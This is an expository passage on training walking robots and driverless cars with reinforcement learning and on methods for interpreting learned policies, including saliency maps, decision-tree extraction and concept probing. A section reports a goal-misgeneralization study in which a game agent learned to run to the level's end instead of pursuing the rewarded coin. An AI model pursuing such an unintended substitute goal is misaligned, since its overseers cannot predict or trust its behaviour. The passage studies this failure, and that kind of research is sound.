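A robot in tall grass can't see the ground, and most robots have no sensor for friction. A simulator can supply both the shape of the ground and its friction. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) used this information to train the four-legged robot ANYmal in two stages. In the first stage, a teacher policy learned to walk by reinforcement learning, with access to the friction, the contact forces and the height of the ground at nine points around each foot.

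A student policy then learned to copy the teacher without any of that information. It received only readings the real robot can provide, such as joint angles and the tilt of the body, along with a record of the last two seconds. The record matters because it contains indirect evidence about the ground. If a foot stops earlier than expected, for example, it has probably hit something. Training minimised

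$$\lVert \bar a - a \rVert^2 + \lVert \bar l - l \rVert^2$$

where $\bar a$ and $a$ are the actions of the teacher and the student, and $\bar l$ and $l$ are the summaries of the terrain that their networks compute internally. This second stage is supervised learning. The student controlled the simulated robot throughout, and the teacher supplied the correct action for every situation the student got into. The student therefore also learned how to recover from its own mistakes.

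When the team trained a similar student network directly by reinforcement learning, it couldn't walk up a slope or climb a step. The student trained with the teacher enabled the real robot to cross mud, snow and running water, although the simulator contained only rigid ground. The robot also climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres with a 10-kilogram load that it had never carried in training. Two robots completed four one-hour missions in an underground search competition, and the walking controller never failed during them. Nobody could have worked out from the training ranges that the policy would cope with mud, so the team had to test it.

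The student also has limits. It is blind, so it would walk off a cliff if an operator directed it to. *SleepWalking* (2026) points out that a student may be restricted to the information and behaviour its teacher represents, and that errors in this representation can carry over to the student. A teacher that is given the exact height of the next step doesn't need to feel for it with a foot, so the student can't learn careful probing by copying the teacher.

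### How much of the gap remains

*HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combined these methods on humanoids, including Boston Dynamics' Atlas. The teacher policy learned to reproduce about three hours of recorded human movement. The student policy received only the robot's own sensor readings and a commanded velocity, and the robot fell on some commands that were rare or missing in the recordings. A further round of reinforcement learning on a wider range of commands largely fixed this.

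The team then gave the same commands to the simulated and the real Atlas and measured how far each settled from the commanded speed.

| Command | Error in the simulator | Error on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Forward at 0.4 m/s | 0.08 m/s | 0.12 m/s |
| Forward at 1.2 m/s | 0.03 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Forward at 2.0 m/s | 0.13 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| Backward at 0.9 m/s | 0.10 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| Fast turn in one direction, 3 rad/s | 0.53 rad/s | 0.60 rad/s |
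| Fast turn in the other direction, 3 rad/s | 0.47 rad/s | 0.42 rad/s |

The differences between the simulated and real robots are small for a machine that can fall over. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gap widens slightly for fast turns, although the real robot was more accurate than the simulated one in one direction. The table covers only planned commands. The team measured resistance to pushes of up to 1,400 newtons only in simulation, so the evidence is weaker for the situations where a fall is most likely.

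Atlas's default controller plans footsteps and tracks them with a physical model rather than using a learned policy to walk. Engineers can inspect this plan. Zhang and colleagues' policy produces a more humanlike walk, but it goes straight from sensor readings to joint commands without producing such a plan.

### Which skills have reached real use

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025) is a survey that rates results from 0 to 5 by where the method has been tested or used. Level 0 is simulation only, level 1 is limited laboratory tests, level 2 is varied laboratory tests, level 3 is confined real-world tests, level 4 is varied real-world tests, and level 5 is use in a commercial product. The ratings are partly subjective, because many papers report a single real-world trial.

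Four-legged walking was the most mature skill. ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics had reported using deep reinforcement learning in their four-legged robots, for work such as inspection and delivery. Two-legged robots had walked outdoors and climbed stairs, but with less varied results, partly because they are less stable and more expensive to test. Object handling was less mature than walking. Reinforcement learning did best when developers could list the objects and tasks in advance, as in grasping or assembling known parts, because they could then write a reward and build a simulation for each one. Developers can't make such a list for tidying an unfamiliar kitchen. Physical cooperation with people was harder still, because human behaviour is difficult to simulate.

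Humanoid robots have since started working in factories. Сергеев (2026), in *На заводе BMW трудоустроили человекоподобных роботов*, reports that Figure 03, a humanoid from the American company Figure, sorts parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and places them in carts in the order the assembly line needs. eWeek's *BMW's Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) describes this as an expansion of BMW's testing, which also includes its plant in Leipzig. The robots are still slower than people, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). This use is probably level 3 or 4 on Tang and colleagues' scale, although the scale applies to learning methods rather than whole robots. Figure has trained its robots to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation, but they learned to handle objects largely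 from human demonstrations.

Those demonstrations train what developers call a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. A robot that only copies people learns little about recovering from its own mistakes, because skilled demonstrators rarely make them. Physical Intelligence, a start-up in San Francisco, used reinforcement learning to address this in a model it announced in November 2025. Robots attempted tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso, and people stepped in to correct them. A value function then estimated whether each action had brought the task closer to completion than expected. The company trained the model on all the actions, with the better ones labeled. In use, the model is instructed to produce actions of the better kind. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the amount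 of work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Training on real robots avoided errors from an inaccurate simulator, but every attempt required robot time and human supervision.

Sports require much faster reactions. In 2023 Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its developers had used real flights to learn corrections for the simulator's errors in motion and sensing. Tang and colleagues note that such policies were still less robust than human pilots, who can race in a wider range of conditions. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, using a single camera, beat human champions in Abu Dhabi. The following month, researchers at ETH Zurich described an ANYmal with a racket arm that played badminton rallies of up to ten shots with people.

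### How robots hurt people

The danger from a robot depends on its weight, strength and speed as well as its policy. The ANYmal that Lee and colleagues tested weighed about 44 kilograms, enough to injure someone below it if it fell on a staircase. A racing drone can cut or strike a bystander, and a robot arm can crush a person against a fixed object. In 1979 a parts-handling robot killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan. That robot followed a conventional program, not a learned policy, as did most of the industrial robots that have injured people since.

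Factories usually protect workers from robot arms with fences and emergency stops that cut the power. Neither measure suits humanoids well, because companies want them to work where people work, and a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone nearby.

In November 2025, Figure's former head of product safety sued the company, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns, including a warning that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. It is unclear from the complaint whether a learned policy caused the malfunction.

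### How Waymo trains its driver

Unlike these robots, a car can usually stop without falling over, but it is far heavier and faster. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, uses reinforcement learning as part of its training and has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. By its own analysis, it has had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Tang and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning for city driving was still limited to simulation and confined tests is therefore out of date.

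Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three systems built from one large model. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator generates simulated traffic, and the Critic evaluates the Driver's driving. (This Critic is not the critic of an actor-critic algorithm.) The Driver trains in the Simulator, where it receives rewards and penalties for its actions, with the Critic's evaluations as feedback. The Critic also searches recordings from real roads for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives for those situations, trains the Driver on them, and tests the retrained Driver in simulation before releasing it.

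The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo uses a process known as distillation, which trains smaller student models to reproduce their behavior at the speed driving requires. The full models act as teachers, as in ANYmal's training, but their advantage over the students is more computing power rather than more information.

On the road, one part of the model combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A slower part, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for example, this part can signal that the car should turn around, even if the lane is physically clear. Another part uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path. The parts exchange learned arrays of numbers that people can't read, but the model also outputs a structured description of objects,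 their properties and the layout of the road. A separate validation layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

An engineer can compare the structured description with the recording and see whether the model missed a cyclist. This is an advantage over a single network with no such outputs. The description does not fully explain the car's choice of path, because the unreadable arrays also influence that choice.

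Using the same underlying model for the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic has another weakness. If that model is wrong about a rare situation, the Driver may handle it badly, the Simulator may simulate it incorrectly and the Critic may approve the result. BCOOLER's ten networks carried a similar risk. Waymo's recordings of real driving help because they don't depend on the Simulator, but the Critic still selects which ones need attention.

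### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Some of Waymo's rivals favour end-to-end driving, in which a single network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* argued against relying on such a network alone, mainly because it is hard to tell how the network reaches a decision. It concluded that a driverless car needs an independent layer that can reject a dangerous path. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, adds that even the best AI models make things up, and a car can't undo a mistake by trying again. Thirumalai also says Waymo tested purely end-to-end systems and found they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates.

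Neither the post nor the interview includes results from those tests. Waymo also has a commercial reason to make the argument, because the standards it recommends favour the company with the longest driving record, according to Axios.

The validation layer checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws, which people can read. But the layer is itself an AI system that uses reinforcement learning, so part of the check may be as hard to explain as the path it is checking. Waymo's cars have also illegally passed stopped school buses, so the layer doesn't catch everything.

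Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies building end-to-end systems, which they say can reason in a humanlike way. In October 2025, before Waymo's post, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, made the case for such systems, arguing that any fixed list of objects and properties leaves out information the planner needs. In Elluswamy's example, a car encounters a group of birds on the road and should wait for those about to cross but go around those staying put. A list of positions and speeds may not capture the difference, but a single network can learn to recognise it from the image. Elluswamy also argued that human judgement is easier to learn from examples than to write down as rules, and that an end-to-end network can still produce readable outputs, such as a map of the occupied space around the car.

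A fatal crash in 2018 shows both a benefit and a drawback of software that classifies objects before planning a car's path. An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. US investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each change discarded the record of her earlier movement, so the software failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The investigators could establish this because the system produced readable classifications, but the classification stage also helped cause the crash by discarding information that the planner needed.

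Waymo's design addresses this problem by passing the learned arrays along with the structured description, and by training the parts together so that driving errors can be used to correct the earlier stages. Waabi describes its system as both end-to-end and interpretable. The two camps therefore agree on more than their slogans suggest. They still disagree about whether a separate system should be able to overrule the network, and about sensors, where Tesla relies on cameras and Waymo insists on lidar and radar as well. These questions are connected, because a validation layer can't reject a path that would hit a pedestrian no sensor has detected.

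## What it means to understand a policy

Waabi describes its driving system as interpretable. That could mean that engineers know what each part of the network does, or only that they can get a readable account of a decision afterwards. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers often claim interpretability without defining it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", but this doesn't specify what must be explained or to whom. People use the word in at least six senses, and a policy can be interpretable in one sense but not in another.

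### Six meanings of interpretability

The weakest form of understanding is access to the parameters, which people can have even for an opaque policy. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that researchers can inspect every quantity in a trained network and still can't say how it chooses one Go move over another. Researchers understand the training code much better, because it fits on a few screens. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, so far at least, understanding requires a compact description. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, but nobody knows a compact way to judge a position in Go. If they are right, some policies are opaque because their tasks are complicated, and better tools will be of limited help.

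A stricter standard, which Lipton calls simulatability, is that a person can work through a decision by hand in a reasonable time. For the network that controlled the TCV tokamak, this would take roughly one multiplication for each of its 266,280 parameters. At five seconds per multiplication, a person would need about 15 days of nonstop work to calculate one set of voltages.

Decomposability, also Lipton's term, requires every input, parameter and calculation to have its own meaning. But apparent meanings can be misleading. In a simple model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, probably because people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated.

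A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for a trained model's decision. Lipton describes a system in which one network chose actions and another put the strategy into words. The second network learned from human players' explanations, so its sentences could sound plausible without matching how the first network chose its actions.

A causal account identifies the internal steps that produce an action and predicts what would happen if someone changed one of them. Mechanistic interpretability aims to provide such accounts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines it as the study of causal, falsifiable explanations of the network itself. A network may have several such accounts, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) argues that researchers should reconsider whether an explanation has to be unique.

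Finally, people may say they understand a policy when they can predict what it will do in new situations. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose two tests of this. In forward simulation, people receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also receive the output and identify what change would produce a different one. Researchers seldom test their explanations on people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) found that only 55 of 238 papers in the field included a user study.

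### Four test cases

The table below applies the six meanings to a PID controller with three settings, a decision tree with ten thousand leaves, a lookup table covering 90 million situations, and a human expert who acts well but misreports their reasons. A decision tree is a branching set of yes-or-no questions, and each leaf is the action at the end of a branch.

| | PID controller | Decision tree | Lookup table | Human expert |
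|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the parameters | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Working by hand | Yes | One decision, but not the whole tree | One decision, but not the whole table | No |
| Parts with a meaning | Yes | Usually | Yes, each number is an expected cost | No |
| Post-hoc explanation | Unnecessary | Unnecessary, since the branch is the explanation | Possible, by comparing costs | Available but false |
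| Causal account | Yes | Yes, though not of why training chose those questions | Yes, from the method that computed it | No |
| Prediction in new situations | Yes for the controller, not for the plant | One case at a time | One case at a time | Often good |

The PID controller's output is

$$u = K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

where $e$ is the current error and the three $K$s are the settings. Suppose a room is 2 degrees too warm, the accumulated error is 30 degree-minutes, and the room is cooling by 0.1 degrees a minute. With settings of 5, 0.1 and 10, the controller opens the cooling valve to 10 + 3 − 1 = 12 percent. Anyone can check this. But if the valve is already fully open on a hot afternoon, the accumulated error keeps growing, and a basic controller will then overcool the room. An engineer who knew the formula and nothing about the room could easily miss this.

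*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) holds that a model people can work through by hand is also decomposable and "algorithmically transparent". Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean understanding the training procedure, for example by proving that it will reach a unique solution. By that definition, the claim about transparency is wrong. If a poorly understood search program had picked the three settings, an engineer could still calculate every output without knowing why the search stopped at those numbers.

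In a balanced decision tree with 10,000 leaves, reaching an action takes about 14 questions, so an engineer can trace a decision in a minute or two. But the whole tree has 9,999 questions, too many for anyone to hold in mind. Lipton therefore denies that decision trees are inherently interpretable, and researchers who want readable trees limit their depth, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does. An engineer would also struggle to tell whether the large tree ever shuts off every pump at once. A computer could find out by checking all the leaves, but this would not give anyone an overall picture of the policy.

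The lookup table is real and comes from ACAS X, a family of systems that detect imminent mid-air collisions and advise pilots or drones how to avoid them. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) studies the drone version, which has five tables for horizontal manoeuvres. Each table covers 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 situations, or nearly 90 million, and gives the expected cost of every possible advisory in each. Reading one table at one situation per second would take almost three years.

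Engineers can nevertheless explain the choices in the collision avoidance policy, because they computed it by dynamic programming from a model of how aircraft move and a reward they wrote themselves. Katz, Moss and colleagues explain two odd features of a simplified version in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). In one region where a collision is imminent, the policy gives no advisory because neither climbing nor descending would prevent it. In another, where the two aircraft are at nearly the same height, the policy waits until it is clear which will pass above the other. The older system, TCAS, used if-then rules that engineers could read, but they found it hard to predict how changing a rule would affect collision risk or the number of alerts.

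Knowing where the table came from doesn't make all of its contents predictable either. Boniol and colleagues converted the five tables into exact diagrams and checked ten properties that earlier researchers had proposed for the system. Four of the ten failed in at least one table, and the counterexamples were also present in the original tables. Either the tables or the researchers' expectations could be wrong. The conversion made the policy much easier to check but no easier to read, because the code for the diagrams runs to about 1.5 million lines.

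Conversely, people can predict a human expert's actions without knowing what causes them. A plant operator might start a second chiller at the right moments and give the outdoor temperature as the reason, but really be reacting to the sound of the first one. Colleagues who believed this explanation would predict the operator's actions well on most days, because the first chiller gets louder as the weather gets hotter. They would be wrong on a mild day when a full building makes it loud. Lipton notes that people may decide by one process and explain by another, so even a sincere explanation is weak evidence of the cause.

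### Input, consequences and reward

A policy acts repeatedly, so people can explain an action by its expected outcomes as well as by the situation that prompted it. Saulières found 54 papers that explain single actions by features of the current state and 31 that use expected outcomes.

One of the two explanations can work where the other fails, even in the plant with two states. The best policy there cools hard whether the plant is cool or warm. Changing the present state would not change the action, so the state does not explain it. The consequences do, since idling leads to less reward in the long run. This explanation depends on the discount factor as well as the reward, because with a low enough discount factor the same reward makes idling the better action.

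To explain an action by its consequences, engineers need to know which consequences the policy's estimates are based on. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that a value function may not contain this information. In their example, an agent can take an upper or a lower route, and on either route the right next move earns 2 and the wrong move earns 1. Both routes are worth 2, so engineers can't tell from the value which route the agent will follow.

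The proof depends on a tie. Running the policy in a simulator shows engineers what happens, which may differ from the outcomes the agent's estimates are based on. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of experience and recorded which future states contributed to its estimates. The agent stopped taking cards too early because it overestimated the chance of going over 21.

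Explaining a policy by its reward is risky because people so readily see goals in behavior. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by the psychologist Fritz Heider in which viewers attributed intentions and personalities to moving geometric shapes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which the only reward came from a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Nothing in the training levels would have contradicted an observer who concluded that the agent was pursuing the coin.

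Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem, but this fix requires designers to know which coincidence to remove. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found the same kind of failure in simple grid worlds under domain randomisation, the technique developers use for walking robots. Training methods that concentrate on situations where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible score were more robust.

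Langosco and colleagues also found that the actor and the critic of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin. An explanation of the actor's moves based on the critic's values could therefore be wrong, and so could any explanation of the TCV policy that relies on its critic.

Understanding a policy also means distinguishing its goals from its side effects. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that action just as good. BCOOLER ran the cooling towers harder, which reduced the chillers' power use and presumably made the fans louder. If a gentler setting had guaranteed the same chiller savings, it would have been at least as good, so the savings count as intended. Guaranteeing the noise would not have improved the gentler setting, so the noise was a side effect. This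 test requires knowing what the agent's own model predicts, and many policies output no predictions.

### Who needs an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that the right explanation depends on how much time people have, how much they already know, and whether they are asking about one decision or a general pattern. The people who deal with a high-stakes policy differ greatly in all three.

An operator usually has the least time. Collision avoidance systems are most active in the last minute before a possible collision. The pilot first receives a traffic alert and then, if the danger grows, a simple instruction, such as to descend at 1,500 feet a minute or more. A list of expected costs would be useless at that point. An operator needs to know what the system is about to do and whether to step in.

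An engineer has days or weeks to investigate and wants a cause that applies beyond one incident. After the Uber crash in Tempe, the useful finding for an engineer was that the system had lost its record of the pedestrian's movement, because the same fault could endanger other people crossing a road.

An investigator needs to find out what happened in a particular case and what would have prevented it. For this, reliable records matter more than a general theory of the network. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast every instruction they issue, with details of the other aircraft, so that regulators and researchers can study the instructions later.

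An injured person or a bereaved family needs to know whether the car should have stopped, and to be able to dispute the answer. They may have no interest in the network itself. Lipton argues that an explanation people can contest must make claims that could turn out to be false, and must come with a way to change the decision if they do. If a company gives the injured person or family the engineer's explanation, they probably can't use it.

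### An exact statement of the gap

The interpretability gap is the distance between measuring a policy's behaviour and explaining it. To quantify this gap, researchers have to specify the policy, the range of situations, the audience and the time that audience has. They can then extend Doshi-Velez and Kim's simulation tests by writing questions about cases the audience has not seen. These questions can cover what the policy will do in a given situation and how its action will change if someone alters a particular input or quantity inside the network.

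Let $b$ be the share of these questions that researchers can answer reliably by running the policy, and $p$ the share that the audience answers correctly from the explanation and past test results, without running it. The gap is

$$G = b - p$$

If $p_0$ is the audience's score from past test results alone, the explanation closes a fraction $(p - p_0)/(b - p_0)$ of the gap. Suppose running the policy answers every question, and engineers get 60 percent right without the explanation and 80 percent with it. The explanation then closes half the gap.

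The questions about internal quantities are meant to catch explanations like the plant operator's, which predict well for the wrong reason. Researchers also have to score dangerous situations separately, because an average can hide failures there. Boniol and colleagues compared the ACAS Xu tables with five neural networks that approximate them. The networks gave the same advice as the tables in 92 to 99 percent of the situations that required no manoeuvre, but in only 57 to 70 percent of those that did. A simplified explanation of a policy could be wrong in the same kinds of situations.

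An explanation closes the gap when, for a stated audience and range, $p$ reaches $b$ in every group of situations that matters. This doesn't require anyone to work through the whole network by hand, and two different explanations could both pass. For the policy that did worse on TCV than in simulation, engineers would have to predict how its voltages change as the plasma's resistivity rises, before running the simulator. They would also have to identify a quantity inside the network that causes the error and show that correcting it restores the right voltages.

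## What interpretability methods have found

Researchers have developed most of their methods for examining learned policies by studying agents that play games, because they can stop a game, change one thing and run it again. This is much harder with a plasma or a chiller plant. In the most informative experiments, researchers change either the game or the numbers inside the network, then check whether the agent acts as their explanation of its behavior predicts.

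### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture of the agent's input that highlights the areas with the most influence on its choice. One common way to make it is to blur a small patch of the screen, run the network again and measure how much the output changes:

$$S(i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(x) - \pi(x_i) \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the original screen, $x_i$ is the same screen with patch $i$ blurred, and $\pi$ gives the network's scores for the possible actions. Repeating this for every patch produces the map.

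In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good agents often open a tunnel through the bricks, which lets the ball bounce around behind them. Saliency maps highlight this tunnel. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested whether this means the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, using a version of the game in which they could move the bricks. If the agent recognised tunnels, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel wherever it went. But the highlighting grew weaker when they moved the bricks left and stronger when they moved them right, so it depended heavily on the tunnel's position.

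The team also studied Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character. They altered the score in four ways, such as holding it fixed or replacing it with random numbers. Every alteration changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because the agent died early, but the highlighting stayed almost the same. The maps therefore correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but they couldn't be used to predict which alterations would do the most harm. Measurements over 1,000 frames also showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and how strongly it was highlighted, although the maps had seemed to highlight closer enemies more strongly. Moving the enemies had almost no effect on the highlighting.

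Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Their own experiments cover two games and one type of agent, so the other claims may still be right. But saliency maps are more useful for forming hypotheses than for supporting them.

Blurring also creates screens that never occur in the game, so the map partly measures how the network reacts to unfamiliar input. The same problem would arise with sensor readings. If an engineer replaced one of the TCV policy's measurements with its average, the combined readings would often be impossible in a real plasma.

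### Copying a network into a decision tree

Policy extraction replaces a network with a simpler policy that behaves in nearly the same way. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER, which trains a decision tree in repeated rounds:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the network itself, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
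2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the records from earlier rounds.
3. Weight each state by the gap between the network's highest and lowest action values.
4. Fit a new tree to a sample drawn according to these weights, then return to step 1.

At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. Running the tree in step 1 matters because the tree's mistakes lead to situations the network would never get into. ANYmal's student policy controlled the simulated robot during training for the same reason.

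The weight in step 3 is

$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the best move might be worth 0.9 and the worst 0.8 while the ball is far away, which gives a weight of 0.1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the values might be 0.9 and −1.1, which gives a weight of 2. The tree then trains on the second kind of state 20 times as often.

Without these weights, a tree can agree with the network in almost every state and still play badly. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which a policy that differs from the best one in a single state earns nothing, while a policy that differs from it almost everywhere earns nearly the full reward. The percentage of matching actions is therefore a poor measure of how well a simple policy can replace a network.

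In Pong, weighting the states made the trees much smaller. The table gives the number of nodes in the smallest tree that reached each score. A perfect score is 21, and each node is a question or an action.

| Score | With VIPER's weights | With ordinary copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

The decision tree for balancing a pole on a moving cart needed only three nodes (one question and two actions). For the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the neural network.

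A tree of that size has the same drawback as the one with 10,000 leaves, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does not count VIPER's deep trees as interpretable. Smaller trees may exist, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER does not achieve the best balance between size and performance. The Pong tree also had an easier task than the network it copied, because it received a few numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity, while the network worked from screen images.

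A tree can also misrepresent the network. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test games. A mathematical check then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not make this mistake. An engineer using the tree to predict the network's behavior would have wrongly expected the network to miss the ball, and could just as easily have overlooked a mistake the network did make.

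This matters less if engineers use the tree as the controller, as Bastani and colleagues intended. The researchers corrected the fault by adding one question at the top of the tree, but they could not rule out other faults in the network.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Concept probing tests whether a network's internal numbers contain a concept that people already use. AlphaZero is a good subject because it learned chess only by playing against itself, so it cannot have copied concepts from human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) defines each concept as a small computer function. One function returns 1 if a player still has both bishops. Others, taken from the chess program Stockfish, score more complex concepts such as king safety.

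The team ran the network on up to 100,000 positions from human games for each concept and recorded the 16,384 numbers that each of its 20 main layers produced. They then fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe:

$$\hat c = w^\top z + b$$

Here $z$ is the list of numbers from one layer, $\hat c$ is the predicted value of the concept, and the fitting procedure pushes most of the weights in $w$ to zero. If the probe works on new positions, that layer contains the information in a simple form. The team also fitted probes to the raw board and to random targets, to rule out a fitting procedure that would succeed on anything.

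Probes predicted many chess concepts more accurately from AlphaZero's inner layers than from the board, which suggests that the network computes them. Early in training, AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning depended mostly on which pieces each side had left. King safety and piece mobility became important only later.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the concept. McGrath and colleagues state that their method measures correlation and not causation. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, addressed this by changing the numbers inside the network. They represented each concept as a direction $v$ and nudged the network's numbers towards it:

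$$\tilde z = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v$$

The settings $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the size of the nudge. The team tested this on chess puzzles grouped by strategic theme. Nudging the network towards a theme made it choose the right move more often in puzzles on that theme, and the directions that had best predicted their concept produced the largest improvements. These improvements are much better evidence that the network uses these concepts.

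The team then looked for concepts that human players might not have. AlphaZero searches possible continuations before it moves, so they looked for directions that distinguished the continuations it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a direction only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if another network could learn it from examples.

Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to its final square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, solely to provoke a pawn advance, and then retreated. The pawn advance weakened the opposing king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work.

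All four grandmasters improved, from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44. Together they matched AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 afterwards. If AlphaZero's score is 100 percent, they closed about 28 percent of the gap. The evidence is weak, because there was no comparison group, the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The grandmasters also learned from examples and had to put the ideas into words themselves.

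Engineers could use probes to test whether the TCV network computes the plasma's shape internally, because the simulator provides the true shape. If a probe recovered the shape, and nudging the network towards a different shape changed the voltages as expected, engineers would have something like the intermediate estimate that a conventional controller provides.

### Planning inside a Sokoban agent

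Circuit-level research tries to identify the steps of a network's computation as well as the information the network contains. The most complete example for a reinforcement-learning agent is a study of one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so planning ahead is valuable because one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by trial and error, without a search program or a built-in model of the game.

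In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square. The probes worked before the agent made those moves, so researchers could draw its intended route on the board. The route often changed as the network ran for longer, for example when the first version was blocked.

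The team then edited the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probes' directions to the network's internal numbers at a few squares to discourage the short route and encourage the first steps of the long one. The agent usually filled in the rest of the long route and followed it. This is strong evidence that the network uses these numbers as a plan, because the researchers changed only the numbers, not the board.

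A second group, Taufeeque and colleagues, worked out part of the mechanism in 2025. Certain sets of numbers in the network represent movement in particular directions, and the network's weights extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When two paths compete, the network tends to keep the one with the larger numbers. An engineer could use this causal account to predict the effect of strengthening one path.

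The Sokoban network is easier to study because it keeps a separate group of numbers for each square of the board, so the researchers knew where to look for a plan. The TCV network has no such layout, and nobody knows in advance whether it computes anything as well defined as a route.

Researchers have started to apply similar methods to robots. In 2025 Häon, Stocking and colleagues found that two open vision-language-action models had internal directions related to ideas such as speed. Strengthening these directions changed a robot's movements, both in simulation and on a real robot arm. This shows that some internal features affect behaviour, but not how the model chooses a whole sequence of movements. The models had learned mainly from demonstrations, so the result may not apply to policies trained by reinforcement learning.

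### Policies made readable by design

Designers can also restrict a policy before training so that people can read at least part of it. Saulières counts 54 papers that build readable policies directly and 34 that fit a readable substitute to an opaque one. Some of the best evidence from real use comes from business systems, where mistakes usually cost money rather than injure people.

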